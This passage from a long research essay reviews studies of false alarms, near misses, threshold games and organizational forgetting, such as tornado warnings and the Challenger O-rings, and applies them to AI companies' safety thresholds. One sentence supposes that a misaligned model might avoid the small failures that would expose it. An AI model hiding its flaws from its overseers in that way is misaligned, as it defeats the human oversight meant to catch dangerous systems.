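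Barron and Ursino (2013) replied in *Underweighting Rare Events in Experience Based Decisions* that people neglect rare events even when sampling error does not explain it. The best evidence on the dispute is a 2018 review by Wulff, Mergenthaler-Canseco and Hertwig, *A Meta-Analytic Review of Two Modes of Learning and the Description-Experience Gap*, which covers more than 70,000 choices by more than 6,000 people. The average gap between people who read the odds and people who sampled was 9.7 percentage points, far smaller than in the 2004 experiment. The gap was about 20 points when people chose between a risky option and a safe one, which is closer to a developer's choice between releasing a model and holding it back.

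Wulff and colleagues found that each side is partly right. Small samples were the largest cause of the gap, and in 36 percent of trials people who sampled freely missed at least one possible outcome. But in trials where people's experience closely matched the true odds, the gap remained in five of six problems. The researchers found less support for another explanation, that people give too much weight to what they saw last. Hertwig and colleagues had reported this effect, but only 10 of 21 earlier and later studies found it, and two found the opposite.

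These two causes need different remedies. People who underrate a danger because they have never encountered it need evidence from outside their own experience, such as simulated attacks or the records of other industries. More data will not do much to help people who know the odds and still give them too little weight, but a rule they agreed to beforehand may help more.

### False alarms in the laboratory

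LeClerc (2014), in *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty*, credits the idea of a false alarm effect to the psychologist Shlomo Breznitz, who wrote about it in the 1980s. Laboratory researchers have since found signs of it with several kinds of alarm. Getty and colleagues found that people responded more slowly to alarms that were more often false. Cotté and colleagues found that drivers complied more with warning systems that gave fewer false alarms. LeClerc also reports that people tolerate a false alarm better if they can tell what caused it.

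LeClerc became interested in false alarms after students ignored good advice. In a game about salting icy roads, a computer aid recommended salt whenever the risk of frost justified the cost, but 25 of its 42 recommendations proved unnecessary. Students followed its advice for an average of three nights before giving up on it.

To find out whether the false alarms were to blame, LeClerc ran a new version of the experiment with 388 students and analyzed the results of 354. LeClerc and Joslyn (2015) later published it in *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making*. Each student decided whether to salt a town's roads on each of 60 nights, 18 of which were freezing. In the game's money, salt cost $1,000 a night and a freeze on an unsalted road cost $5,000, so salting paid whenever the chance of a freeze was 20 percent or more. The decision aid recommended salting at a different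 level of risk for each group, and some students in each group also saw the probability of a freeze.

| Chance of a freeze at which the aid advised salt | Nights with advice to salt | False alarms | Freezes missed | Trust (1 to 6) | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 56 | 38 | 0 | 2.33 | 1.05 |
| 20% | 45 | 29 | 2 | 2.63 | 1.16 |
| 30% | 30 | 18 | 6 | 2.74 | 1.17 |
| 40% | 15 | 8 | 11 | 2.76 | 1.00 |

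A compliance score of 1.00 means that students took the advised action no more often than students who never saw the advice. Trust rose as false alarms fell, but by less than half a point on the six-point scale. Compliance was best at the middle false alarm levels. At the 40 percent level the advice made no difference on average, and LeClerc suspects that the missed freezes had begun to make students less willing to follow it. InsuranceNewsNet's *Bad Weather Warnings Most Effective If Probability Included, New Research Suggests* quotes LeClerc and Joslyn as saying that the study provided the first evidence they knew of for a significant cry wolf effect on weather decisions in a controlled experiment. They judged the effect to be moderate.

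In every group, more than half of the recommendations to salt were false alarms, so the experiment compared a bad record with slightly better ones. A larger improvement might have had a larger effect. The effect is even less certain outside the laboratory. Dillon, writing for PreventionWeb, cites a study that did not find it in evacuations before two 1996 hurricanes.

Telling students the probability of a freeze helped more than reducing false alarms. Among students who saw only the advice, raising the aid's threshold from 20 to 30 percent made no significant difference to their trust, compliance or decisions. Adding the probability at the 20 percent threshold cut the expected cost of their decisions from $1,050 to $991 a night. Always following the advice would have cost $920, so adding the probability closed almost half the gap. Compliance rose from 1.11 to 1.20. Trust also seemed to rise,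 though that difference could more easily have been due to chance.

AI developers who say only that they "could not rule out" a danger give no probability. LeClerc's results suggest that they would do better to publish an estimate than to raise a threshold just to avoid false alarms. But publishing a low probability can backfire. In an earlier version of the game, when the chance of a freeze was about 17 to 23 percent and salting was still worthwhile, students who saw the probability salted less than students who saw only a temperature forecast. Catastrophic risks from AI may present the same problem, since even an unlikely catastrophe can justify precautions.

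LeClerc proposed expressing such a risk relative to its usual level. He cites an estimate that a smoker's chance of lung cancer is about 1.25 percent, almost six times a nonsmoker's. The percentage alone may not sound alarming. But such comparisons can make people overcautious, so it seems best to give both the percentage and the comparison, and to say how bad the outcome would be.

### From students to committees

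Expertise does not obviously protect people from mistaking luck for success. NASA staff judged the lucky manager as generously as students did, and professional risk experts relaxed after near misses much as the public did. A safety committee at an AI company should expect its members to do the same, even if they all know the official risk estimate.

A committee has forecasts and other people's records, which Hertwig's students did not. But its members gain less from pooling their experience than the students would have, because they all lived through the same 18 quiet months and so have only one sample among them. Each student had a separate sample, so ten students together would almost certainly have seen a loss that came up 10 percent of the time.

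The effect sizes are a poor guide to what a committee would do. Olschewski et al. (2023), in *The future of decisions from experience*, note that researchers have mostly studied a simplified task in which people choose repeatedly between two options based on numbers. The 32-point loss in Hertwig's experiment cost a student 64 cents. LeClerc's students learned each night whether the road had frozen, while a committee may see only a few threshold crossings a year and never find out whether one that passed without incident was a false alarm or a near miss. This uncertainty could weaken the false alarm effect, because nobody can show that the warning was wrong, or strengthen it, because a company under commercial pressure has a reason to assume the warning was wrong.

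The students in Hertwig's and LeClerc's experiments also decided alone, whereas members of a committee can correct one another or talk one another into relaxing. Experiments on groups that must cooperate to avoid crossing a threshold come closer to a committee's situation.

The contrast between "it held" and "it almost happened" is probably the easiest of these findings for a committee to use, because the committee can choose how to describe a threshold crossing that passes without incident. It could require whoever writes the report to say what, if anything, tested the safeguards and what would have happened if they had failed.

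## Experiments on groups cooperating to avoid a threshold

A company that holds back a dangerous model gains little safety if its rivals carry on. Researchers study such problems with the collective-risk game, in which players pay into a common fund and may all lose the money they kept if the total falls short of a threshold. Most of these researchers were thinking of climate change and used payments to represent cuts in emissions. For AI, payments would represent restraint that sets a company back, such as delaying a release. The threshold would then be the total restraint the group needs, not a level of AI capability.

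### Paying to prevent a shared loss

Milinski and colleagues introduced the game in 2008. Six students each received €40 and played ten rounds. In each round, every player paid €0, €2 or €4 into a shared fund, without talking to the others. If the fund reached €120 by the end, the players kept whatever they had left. If it didn't, they lost it all with a probability they knew from the start.

When the probability of losing their remaining money was 90 percent, five of ten groups reached €120. One group in ten did so at 50 percent, and none at 10 percent. The failures at 10 percent made sense, because a player who paid nothing could expect to keep €36, while one who paid a fair share kept only €20. At 50 percent, the two choices were worth the same on average. At 90 percent, players in a group that paid nothing could expect to keep only €4 each, so the five failures were costly mistakes.

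Even a moderate fall in risk can leave a group's contributions too low. In *Assessing the effects of pandemic risk on cooperation and social norms*, people played repeatedly while the risk of loss changed between 90 and 60 percent. The group needed an average of 50 units from each player. In the first wave of the study, players contributed an average of about 50.8 units at the higher risk and 48.4 at the lower one. The drop was only about 5 percent, but it left the average just short of 50. If AI companies lower their estimate of the risk after a warning threshold passes without incident, their cooperation could also fall short of what is needed, even if the lower estimate is correct.

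### Why a known threshold helps

*Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes* (Barrett, 2013) explains when fear of a disaster should be enough to make a group cooperate. Many shared problems are prisoner's dilemmas, in which each player does better by not contributing, whatever the others do, although all would do better if everyone contributed. A threshold that everyone knows can turn the problem into a coordination game, in which each player wants to contribute as long as the others do.

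In Milinski's game at 90 percent risk, if five players have each paid €20 and the sixth does too, the fund reaches €120 and the sixth player keeps €20. If the sixth pays nothing, the fund falls short and that player keeps only €4 on average, so paying is in the player's own interest. But if nobody else pays, a single player's contribution is wasted, so the group can also settle on paying nothing. The players need a way to agree on the better outcome, and Barrett thinks half of Milinski's groups failed mainly because they weren't allowed to communicate.

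According to Barrett, a treaty would solve this problem. If one of six members left, the other five would do best to cut their combined payment to €84, leaving the sixth to choose between paying the last €36 and risking the disaster. The sixth would end up with about €4 either way, compared with €20 inside the treaty, so it would have no reason to leave.

Barrett's result depends on a large loss. In one of his examples, 20 countries benefit as a group from preventing the catastrophe if each would otherwise lose at least 50 units. But each country has a selfish reason to do its share only if it would otherwise lose at least 420.5 units. Between those figures, the countries still face a prisoner's dilemma, even though they all know the threshold.

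In Barrett's model, uncertainty about the threshold usually destroys the incentive to cooperate, while uncertainty about the size of the loss makes little difference if the expected loss is large. When nobody knows how much is enough, each contribution slightly lowers the chance of disaster instead of deciding whether it happens, and most of the benefit goes to other people.

### How narrow the range had to be

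In 2012, Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg tested this theory with a known threshold and a very uncertain one. They later added three versions with narrower ranges of uncertainty. *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points* (Barrett and Dannenberg 2014) reports all five versions, which involved 500 German students in groups of ten.

Each student could contribute up to 20 poker chips, ten costing €0.10 each and ten costing €1 each. Each contributed chip earned every group member €0.05. If the group fell short of the threshold, each member lost €15. The threshold was 150 chips in one version. In the others, a computer drew it at random from a range centered on 150 after everyone had contributed. Before contributing, each student proposed a group target and pledged an individual contribution, but neither was binding.

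To see how uncertainty makes free-riding pay, suppose the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere from 140 to 160, and all ten players plan to contribute 16 chips. The total of 160 would make them safe. One player then considers holding back six of the expensive chips:

- The player saves €6 and gives up €0.30 in benefits from those chips, for a net gain of €5.70.
- The total falls to 154, so the chance of losing €15 rises from zero to 6/20, or 30 percent. This costs the player €4.50 on average.

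The player ends up €1.20 ahead. But if all ten players do the same, the total falls to 100 and disaster is certain. Each player saves €6 but loses €15 and €3 in benefits, ending up €12 worse off than if everyone had paid.

With a range of 145 to 155, holding back six chips from a safe total of 155 would raise the chance of disaster by 60 percentage points. That would cost the player €9 on average, more than the €5.70 gained. In general, if the range is w chips wide, one more chip lowers the chance of disaster by 1/w, which is worth 15/w euros to the person paying for it. An expensive chip costs €0.95 after its €0.05 benefit, so it is worth buying only if:

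w ≤ 15/0.95 ≈ 15.8 chips

Barrett and Dannenberg therefore predicted that groups would cooperate when the range was 10 chips wide but not when it was 20. In all five versions, paying enough to be completely safe was worth it for the group as a whole.

| Threshold (chips) | Average pledge per player | Average contribution per player | Players who kept their pledge | Outcome for the ten groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
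| 150 | 14.7 | 15.1 | 98% | 8 avoided disaster |
| 145 to 155 | 15.1 | 15.4 | 80% | 4 were completely safe; 6 had a 30–80% chance |
| 140 to 160 | 15.1 | 11.7 | 55% | None avoided disaster |
| 135 to 165 | 15.4 | 11.3 | 46% | None avoided disaster |
| 100 to 200 | 15.8 | 7.7 | 18% | 1 had a 7% chance; 9 had none |

Cooperation collapsed about where the theory predicted, though contributions stayed above the zero that pure self-interest would imply. Pledges did not fall with contributions. Players pledged as much when the threshold range was 140 to 160 as when it was 145 to 155, and they pledged the most in the version where they contributed the least. If AI companies are in a similar position, their public promises may stay ambitious long after they have stopped intending to keep them.

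### How an uneventful crossing could blur the next threshold

When a company announces a capability threshold, it gives other companies an estimate of where serious danger begins. If a model passes the threshold and nothing happens, they may conclude that the danger begins somewhere else and become less sure where to stop next time. According to Barrett's theory, that uncertainty could be enough to end cooperation.

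An uneventful crossing can reduce uncertainty about where the threshold is. If everyone thought it could be anywhere from 100 to 200 on some scale of capability, reaching 150 safely would rule out the lower half of that range. But a safe crossing doesn't prove that the threshold was in the wrong place, because the group may have been lucky. In Milinski's 90 percent game, a group that fell short still had a 10 percent chance of keeping its money, even though the threshold was exactly where the players had been told.

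People become more uncertain about where the danger line is when a precise estimate they trusted turns out to be wrong. Suppose each of ten companies would lose 15 units in a disaster, and a company gains 0.95 units from each further point of capability. Experts say the danger line is between 145 and 155. People think there is an 80 percent chance that the experts are right and a 20 percent chance that the line is anywhere from 145 to 260. At 145, the next point has about an 8.2 percent chance of causing a disaster. The company's expected loss from that point is 1.23 units, more than the 0.95 it would gain, so it should stop.

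One company continues to 160 anyway, and nothing happens. The experts were wrong, and the line could now be anywhere from 160 to 260. The next point has a 1 percent chance of causing a disaster, so the company gains by going on because its own average loss is only 0.15 units. But the ten companies together lose an average of 1.5 units, which is still more than the 0.95 that one of them gains. The companies have correctly learned that the next point is less dangerous than they had thought. But self-interest is no longer enough to stop each of them, so they now need an agreement they can enforce.

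This example concerns a single danger, and the doubt should spread to thresholds for other dangers only where they share assumptions.

Once people stop trusting an estimate, they may not agree on the odds either. *On the Provision of Public Goods with Probabilistic and Ambiguous Thresholds* (Dannenberg, Löschel and colleagues, 2015) compared groups that knew the odds of each possible threshold with groups that didn't. Cooperation suffered most when the odds were unknown, according to a summary in *The Conditional Value of Costly Information in Collective-Risk Dilemmas* (Fernández Domingos, Ichinose and colleagues, 2026). But *Collective action within an environment of unknown unknowns* notes that other researchers found no significant difference, so the extra harm from unknown odds is less certain than the harm from a wide range of possible thresholds.

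An uneventful crossing can also weaken cooperation by lowering the estimated chance of disaster, even if everyone knows where the danger begins. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, model two AI firms that choose how fast to advance while safety research improves at a steady pace. Both firms risk a disaster whenever the more advanced one gets ahead of safety. Racing is the only stable outcome when the risk is low, and the firms hold back when it is high. In between, they may do either, depending on what each expects of the other. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) reaches a similar result for countries, which face a coordination problem only if they think the risk of catastrophe is high enough. A lower estimate therefore weakens cooperation most when it falls below the level needed to sustain restraint.

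Better tests could again narrow the range where the threshold might lie, but someone has to pay for them. In Fernández Domingos and colleagues' model, players can buy the exact location of the threshold before deciding whether to contribute. The information is never worth more to the buyer than the cost of contributing, so players buy it only when it is much cheaper than contributing. If buyers share what they learn with their group, cooperation emerges at lower levels of risk. This is a reason for AI companies to jointly fund expensive studies, such as long laboratory trials, and publish the results.

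Where fear of the threshold isn't enough, Barrett and Dannenberg recommend penalties that the parties impose themselves. Their example is the Montreal Protocol, the ozone treaty, which restricts trade with countries that don't join. Cooperation is also easier in small groups. In Barrett's model, a treaty among up to three countries can sustain full cooperation even without a catastrophe to fear. Secrecy makes restraint harder. Fudenberg and Koh find that firms have more reason to abandon restraint if they can build a lead before their rivals see it.

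### Warnings that arrive midway

Barrett and Dannenberg's students made a single decision, whereas AI companies can watch one another and adjust. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* (Hurlstone, White and Newell, 2025) describes a ten-round game with 240 people in groups of six. Each player started with $40, and a group whose contributions fell short of a threshold lost 90 percent of its remaining money. Some groups knew that the threshold was $120. The rest knew only that it was between $0 and $240, but some of these groups received an unexpected warning in round six that narrowed the range.

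| What players knew about the threshold | Average group total | Average chance of avoiding disaster |
|---|---|---|
| $120 throughout | $119 | 90% |
| $0 to $240 throughout | $101 | 42% |
| Narrowed to $84–$156 in round six | $109 | 38% |
| Narrowed to $108–$132 in round six | $124 | 61% |

The precise warning clearly raised contributions in the second half of the game, while the vague one had no significant effect. Whether the precise warning prevented disasters is less certain, because with only ten groups in each condition, the difference between 42 and 61 percent could be due to chance. Even after that warning, only two of the ten groups paid the $132 needed to be completely safe.

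These results are partly encouraging because groups that started with a very vague threshold could still respond to a better one. But the warning came from the experimenters, who had not been wrong before. An AI company that announced a new threshold after the last one was crossed without incident would have to persuade people who remember that nothing happened.

*Cooperation in the face of disaster* (Luistro Jonsson and Jonsson, 2025) found that moderate uncertainty can increase cooperation. In the experiment, 884 people in Sweden and the Philippines played 20 rounds in groups of four. Each player received 20 units a round, and in most versions the group had to contribute 60 units to be safe. The computer checked the group's total in randomly chosen rounds, and if it was too low, the players usually lost everything they had earned so far. When the threshold could be anywhere from 50 to 70,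 players contributed more than when it was always 60, and their contributions moved toward 70, the total guaranteed to be safe.

This fits Barrett's theory better than it first appears, because how much uncertainty a group can tolerate depends on how much its members stand to lose. Holding back one unit gained a player 0.6 units but, given a 40 percent chance of a check, raised the chance of losing everything by about 2 percentage points. Paying was therefore worthwhile for anyone with more than about 30 units to lose, which most players would have had within two or three rounds.

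Groups that contributed too little before the first check faced no penalty, which is the closest any of these experiments comes to crossing a threshold without incident. Swedish players contributed more than a control group even in those early rounds. Filipino players did not contribute significantly more, and Luistro Jonsson and Jonsson suggest that they put off larger contributions until the checks became real. Groups that narrowly failed a check cut their contributions sharply in the next round before raising them again, much as individuals often relax after a near miss. However, players knew the threshold or its range throughout, so they learned nothing new about where it was when a low contribution went unpenalized.

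### The missing experiment

None of these experiments tests whether crossing one threshold without incident weakens cooperation at a second. Hurlstone and colleagues call for related experiments on warnings that move the expected threshold, but they have in mind a threshold that turns out to be nearer than people thought.

A suitable experiment would have two stages. An adviser would tell each group where the first threshold probably was, and the group would then fall short of it without any loss. The same adviser would then announce a second threshold, for a new danger with its own loss. Before contributing, players would say how wide a range they thought the second threshold could lie in. Other groups would play only the second stage, for comparison.

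The computer could set everyone's first-stage contributions, as Tavoni and colleagues did for the first three rounds of a similar game. Groups shouldn't choose whether to fall short in the first stage, because uncooperative groups would do so more often and would probably contribute less in the second stage anyway. The experimenters would also vary the explanation they gave players for why no loss had followed. They would tell some that the adviser had put the threshold in the wrong place, some that the group had been lucky, some that a safeguard had protected them, and some nothing. In other groups, a new adviser would announce the second threshold.

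If an uneventful crossing makes players less certain where the next threshold lies, those who learn that the adviser was wrong should give a wider range for it and contribute less, and a new adviser should reverse much of both effects. If players contribute just as little after learning that they were merely lucky, complacency is the more likely cause. The experiment would need to be larger than most earlier ones. An 80 percent chance of detecting a fall in the success rate from 70 to 40 percent would require about 40 groups in each condition, four times as many as Hurlstone and colleagues had.

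## Field data from weather warnings, rockets, airlines and drug makers

Nobody has run that experiment, so the nearest evidence from outside the laboratory comes from industries that keep records of their warnings and failures. Researchers have used these records to study whether people ignore warnings after false alarms, whether organizations learn from failures and near misses, and how long the lessons last. The people in these records faced real dangers, but researchers couldn't choose who experienced a false alarm or an accident, which makes causes harder to establish.

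### Tornado warnings

About three in four tornado warnings in the United States are false alarms. The National Weather Service issues each warning for a particular area and period, and counts it as false if it can't confirm that a tornado touched down there in that time. The share of warnings that are false, called the false-alarm ratio, varies from place to place, so researchers can compare areas with higher and lower ratios.

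Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, compared tornado casualties from 1986 to 2004 in areas with different false-alarm ratios. They used regression to estimate the effect of false alarms while allowing for other factors, such as a tornado's strength and how much advance warning people had. Where the local false-alarm ratio was one standard deviation higher (roughly the typical gap between an area and the average), deaths were 12 to 29 percent higher and injuries 14 to 32 percent higher.

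This evidence is indirect because Simmons and Sutter counted casualties but did not observe whether people took shelter. Some other factor could raise both the false-alarm rate and casualties. For example, a thinly populated county has fewer people to confirm a tornado, so more warnings may be recorded as false alarms, and ambulances may also take longer to arrive. Regression can correct for such differences only if researchers have measured them.

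For *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, Trainor, Nagele and colleagues interviewed 804 people by telephone about what they had done during 17 tornadoes or tornado warnings between 2008 and 2010, in each case within a month of the event. People in counties with higher false-alarm ratios were less likely to have acted. The researchers estimated that when the ratio was ten percentage points higher, the odds of taking any protective action were about 18 percent lower, and the odds of sheltering rather than doing nothing were about 39 percent lower. They rightly urged caution about this result. The 804 people lived in only 17 places, so other differences among those places could explain it, and the response rate was 11 percent.

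Four years later, a much larger study, *Cry Wolf Effect?* by Lim, Liu and Egnoto, found no such effect. It used four online surveys, conducted in 2016, of 4,162 adults in twelve southeastern states. The official false-alarm ratio in a person's county did not predict whether that person had acted on a warning. The reported figures imply that a ratio ten points higher changed the odds of acting by somewhere between a 6 percent fall and a 15 percent rise, so the sample was large enough to rule out the 18 percent fall in the earlier study.

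Trainor and colleagues asked about one recent event, while Lim and colleagues asked people to remember a past tornado. Faulty memories could hide a real effect in Lim's study. Phone alerts and social media had also spread between the two studies, and may have changed how people respond to warnings.

It is also unclear how a false-alarm ratio could influence people who don't know its value. The residents in the 2016 surveys guessed on average that 39 percent of their tornado warnings were false, while the official figure for their counties averaged about 87 percent. Their guesses did not correlate with the official figures. In the telephone survey, 65 percent of people rated the frequency of false alarms at 1 or 2 on a ten-point scale, although more than half of all warnings were false in most of their areas.

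One reason is that nobody tells the public afterwards which warnings were false. People also disagree about what a false alarm is. In the telephone sample, 41 percent defined it as a reasonable warning of an event that then didn't happen, and 35 percent defined it as a warning issued without good cause. People who hold the second view may not count most official false alarms. Repeated warnings with no event could still make them feel safer without changing any estimate they give in a survey, as Dillon and Tinsley suspected of people in their near-miss experiments. That would explain how the actual false alarm ratio affects behavior when the perceived ratio does not, but so would some unmeasured difference between counties.

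Studies of perceived false alarms conflict too. *False Alarms and Missed Events* (Ripberger, Silva and colleagues, 2015) found that people who thought their warning system made more errors trusted the Weather Service less, and that people with less trust were less inclined to act on a hypothetical warning. Lim and colleagues found the opposite for past behavior: people who thought false alarms were more common were slightly more likely to have acted. Perhaps acting on warnings made false alarms seem more common, since people who sheltered unnecessarily are likely to remember it. In the same surveys, 58 percent said a false alarm would make them more likely to heed the next warning, and 44 percent said it would make them more critical of it. Respondents reported more relief and gratitude after a false alarm than during a warning, and no more anger.

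These studies suggest that a false alarm effect may exist for tornadoes but is weaker and less reliable than the fable implies. They also suggest that people misjudge how often false alarms occur. Trainor and colleagues found that people who trusted their local weather providers thought false alarms were rarer, regardless of the official false alarm ratio. If the public judges AI companies in the same way, its view of a threshold crossed without incident will depend partly on whether it already trusted the company that gave the warning.

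Forecasters have since tried to reduce false alarms. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice*, their skill had not changed, but they had adopted "a higher threshold for warning". They therefore gave fewer false alarms, but missed more tornadoes and gave people less time to take cover. Simmons told the newspaper that he still sees merit in reducing false alarms. An AI developer that raises a threshold without improving its tests also accepts more missed dangers in exchange for fewer false alarms, and it knows less than forecasters do about how much harm a missed warning would cause.

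### Rocket launches

Crossing a warning threshold without incident looks like a success, so it matters whether organizations learn as much from success as from failure. Madsen and Desai (2010) studied this in the space industry in *Failing to Learn?*. According to *Making the Most of Failure*, a summary for managers in strategy+business, they analyzed more than 4,600 launches by organizations in nine countries between 1957 and 2004, of which 426 failed. They used regression to relate each launch's chance of failure to the number of successes and failures the organization had already had. Organizations learned more from failures than from successes, and what they learned from failures lasted longer.

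This is plausible because people have to look for a cause after a failure. Investigators of the 2003 loss of the space shuttle Columbia went through 30,000 documents and conducted more than 200 interviews, and few organizations examine a successful flight that closely.

However, the statistical method can show learning where there is none. Suppose a company's launches go success, success, success, failure, success, success, failure. If we group them by the number of earlier failures, the first group has three successes and then a failure, and the second has two successes and then a failure. Each failure ends its group, because the next launch has one more past failure, so the failure always comes after the most successes in its group. The regression therefore makes past successes look harmful and, to balance this, makes past failures look helpful, even if pure chance decides every launch.

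*The Empirics of Learning from Failure* reports that the usual regression tended to produce "statistically significant" learning from failure even in random data, where no learning was possible. The researchers also applied it to more than 111,000 American liver transplants from 1989 to 2011. Hospitals again appeared to learn from deaths, but the apparent effect was only about half as large as in the random data. When the researchers used a method that avoids this problem, they found no direct evidence of learning. After a patient died within a day of surgery, the next patient at the same hospital was about 0.7 percentage points more likely to die that soon. The average risk was just over 1 percent.

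Madsen and Desai's study is one of several that used a regression of this type. Theirs differed in its details, so their result may still hold, and rocket engineers may well learn more from an explosion than surgeons do from the death of a very sick patient. But the study is no longer strong evidence on its own. *Driven to Distraction*, a later paper on how organizations respond to human error, describes the research on learning from failure as inconclusive and even conflicting.

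### Near misses at airlines

Commercial flying is now so safe that airlines have few accidents to learn from. Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley (2016), in *Airline Safety Improvement Through Experience with Near-Misses*, put the risk at 0.003 deaths per 100 million passengers. Further improvement therefore depends partly on learning from near misses.

Madsen and colleagues used regression on records from 1990 to 2007 to test whether US airlines' safety records improved after accidents and near misses. Airlines improved after their own accidents and those of other airlines. They also improved after near misses with obvious signs of serious danger, but not after ones that looked harmless.

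Airlines improved after alarming near misses but not after harmless-looking ones. This fits the hurricane experiments, in which people took more care if a near miss reminded them of what could have happened. Some of the improvement after an airline's own accidents could be chance, since a more ordinary year tends to follow an unusually bad one. But chance doesn't explain the difference between the two kinds of near miss, and it is a poor explanation for why airlines improved after another airline's accident.

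According to Madsen, airlines pay more attention to near misses than any other industry in the world. But he told The Daily Universe (*BYU study shows inspecting airline near misses could improve safety*, 2016) that the seemingly benign ones "might be slipping through the cracks". Airlines focused on risks that had already caused accidents and paid less attention to those that might cause one in future. If an industry with so much practice has this weakness, AI companies should expect to have it too. Crossing a warning threshold without incident usually looks benign, and for the worst harms covered by company policies, there is no earlier accident to compare it with.

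### Drug makers after a serious error

Haunschild, Polidoro and Chandler (2015), in *Organizational Oscillation Between Learning and Forgetting*, argue that a serious error pushes organizations toward safety and away from goals such as efficiency and innovation. As the error's influence weakens, organizations return to those other goals, new errors follow, and the cycle repeats. The researchers developed this theory from NASA's two shuttle disasters and tested it on drug companies.

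UT Austin News' *On Anniversary of Challenger Explosion, Study Examines Why Organizations Repeat Big Mistakes* (2016) describes a study of all 146 companies that introduced an approved drug in the United States from 1997 to 2004. In that period, 48 of them had a serious error, such as withdrawing a drug on safety grounds, failing to win approval for a new one, or having to add a prominent "boxed" warning to a label. The researchers measured attention to innovation by counting patent applications, and attention to safety by counting drug tests and scientific articles linked to new clinical trials. After a serious error, patent applications fell significantly while testing and publication rose, but the extra caution declined over time.

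These measures could have other explanations. A regulator may demand further trials after a safety problem, which would make testing rise and later fall even if managers' attention never changed. Patent applications might fall because a company that has lost a major drug has less to spend on research. Still, the two measures moved in opposite directions, as the theory predicts, and Polidoro said that no data point supported the idea that a company can excel at both goals at once.

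A company can forget the lessons of a failure when employees leave, new executives arrive, investors become impatient or managers reorganize departments. In Becker's Hospital Review's *After catastrophic failure, why don't some organizations learn?*, Polidoro adds that the press and public move on, and that early success in preventing a repeat gives the company a false sense of security. An AI company that has a year without incidents after adding safeguards may feel the same false security.

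### How long vigilance lasts

None of these studies gives an AI company a usable estimate of how long vigilance lasts. The drug study covers only eight years, and its main finding is that caution declines, not how fast it would decline elsewhere. Trainor and colleagues averaged false alarms over three years, but they list how long a false alarm affects people as an open question.

A simple model at least shows why reminders matter. Liu and Triantis, in *A Dynamic Model on Organizational Learning and Forgetting based on "Serious" Errors*, simulate a company whose attention to safety jumps after an error and then erodes in proportion to how much is left. Without another error, attention after t years is:

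A(t) = A(0) × e^(−t/T)

Here A(0) is the attention just after the error and T sets the speed of forgetting. If T is three years, a figure chosen only for illustration, half the attention is gone after about 25 months. The table assumes each reminder fully restores attention.

| Years between reminders | Attention just before the next reminder | Average attention |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 72% | 85% |
| 5 | 19% | 49% |
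| 10 | 4% | 29% |

In the simulations, companies that emphasized safety had fewer errors and so learned less from failure. Liu and Triantis used no new data, so this result follows from their assumptions, but real companies also get fewer reminders that they need safeguards as those safeguards improve.

Other companies' disasters can also serve as reminders of risk. Airlines improved after other airlines' accidents, so AI companies could benefit from sharing detailed accounts of incidents and close calls. A rule can also help keep a safeguard in place after the concern that led to it fades, if the rule requires the safeguard to stay in force until someone produces evidence that it isn't needed.

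### Many small failures, or none

Records like these can show that people became less careful, but rarely that they became too careless. If 60 percent of a county's tornado warnings are false, each warning has a 40 percent chance of being right. If 90 percent are false, that chance is only 10 percent, and residents have a sound reason to respond less often. Even the extra deaths that Simmons and Sutter found don't prove that residents were wrong, because a full accounting would also include the time and trouble people saved by ignoring warnings when no tornado came. A drug company that returns to innovation after fixing a fault may likewise be right to do so, unless new errors follow.

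These industries also had many failures to study. About one launch in eleven failed, and a third of the drug companies had a serious error within eight years. Rocket failures are also high profile and hard to conceal (University of Colorado Denver, *Business School researcher finds organizations learn more from failure than success*, 2010). By contrast, if each crossing of an AI threshold carried a small chance of catastrophe, many crossings could happen before the first catastrophe. Until then, companies that learn mainly from failure would learn almost nothing about the danger, and the first failure could cause intolerable harm.

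AI companies have many smaller failures, such as users getting past a filter. These are useful warnings of a larger disaster only if they share its causes. A faulty valve can destroy a cheap rocket as easily as an expensive one, so engineers who find the fault after losing a cheap rocket may prevent the larger loss. Similarly, a company can learn something about misuse risk when users often defeat its filter. It learns much less about misalignment risk, because a misaligned model might avoid the small failures that would expose it.

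## Case histories: the space shuttle and genetic engineering

Case histories can follow a group of engineers from one decision to the next, which statistical studies can't do, though they can suggest whether organizations learn from failure. In two well-documented cases, an institution relaxed its own safety standard while no disaster occurred. NASA came to accept damage to the space shuttle's booster rockets, and in January 1986 Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff, killing its crew of seven. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) loosened its rules on genetic engineering, and the epidemics that some biologists had feared did not occur.

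### How NASA came to accept O-ring damage

Each of the shuttle's two boosters was a stack of steel segments filled with solid fuel. Two rubber O-rings sealed each joint between segments, the second as a backup, and putty was supposed to keep hot gas away from both rings. According to the Rogers Commission's *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident* (1986), neither NASA nor Morton Thiokol, the company that built the boosters, expected the gas to touch the rings. When it did, both organizations raised the amount of damage they considered acceptable.

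The first warning came in 1977, four years before the first flight, when Thiokol filled a motor case with water under high pressure and found that the joint opened under load. The design assumed it would close. Leon Ray, an engineer at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, wrote that leaving the design unchanged was "unacceptable". Over the next two years he drafted two memos objecting to the joint, the first of which warned of "catastrophic failure". The Commission found no reply to either memo.

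| Date | What engineers found | How the program accepted it |
|---|---|---|
| November 1981 | On the second flight, hot gas ate 0.053 inches into a primary ring | Nobody raised it at the reviews before the next flight |
| December 1982 to March 1983 | Tests confirmed that the backup ring might not seal once the joint opened | NASA reclassified the joint as having no reliable backup, then waived its own rule requiring one |
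| February to March 1984 | Two primary rings eroded on one flight | Thiokol calculated that erosion could not exceed 0.090 inches, and a ring with 0.095 inches missing had sealed in the laboratory |
| January to February 1985 | On the coldest launch so far, at 53°F, gas got past primary rings and heated a backup ring | Thiokol called the condition "not desirable but acceptable" |
| April to July 1985 | A primary ring never sealed and lost 0.171 inches, and its backup eroded too | Marshall imposed a "launch constraint", which its project manager then waived for every later flight |
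| December 1985 to January 1986 | Rings had suffered more damage in October and November | Thiokol asked NASA to close the problem, and Marshall's records listed it as closed five days before Challenger flew |

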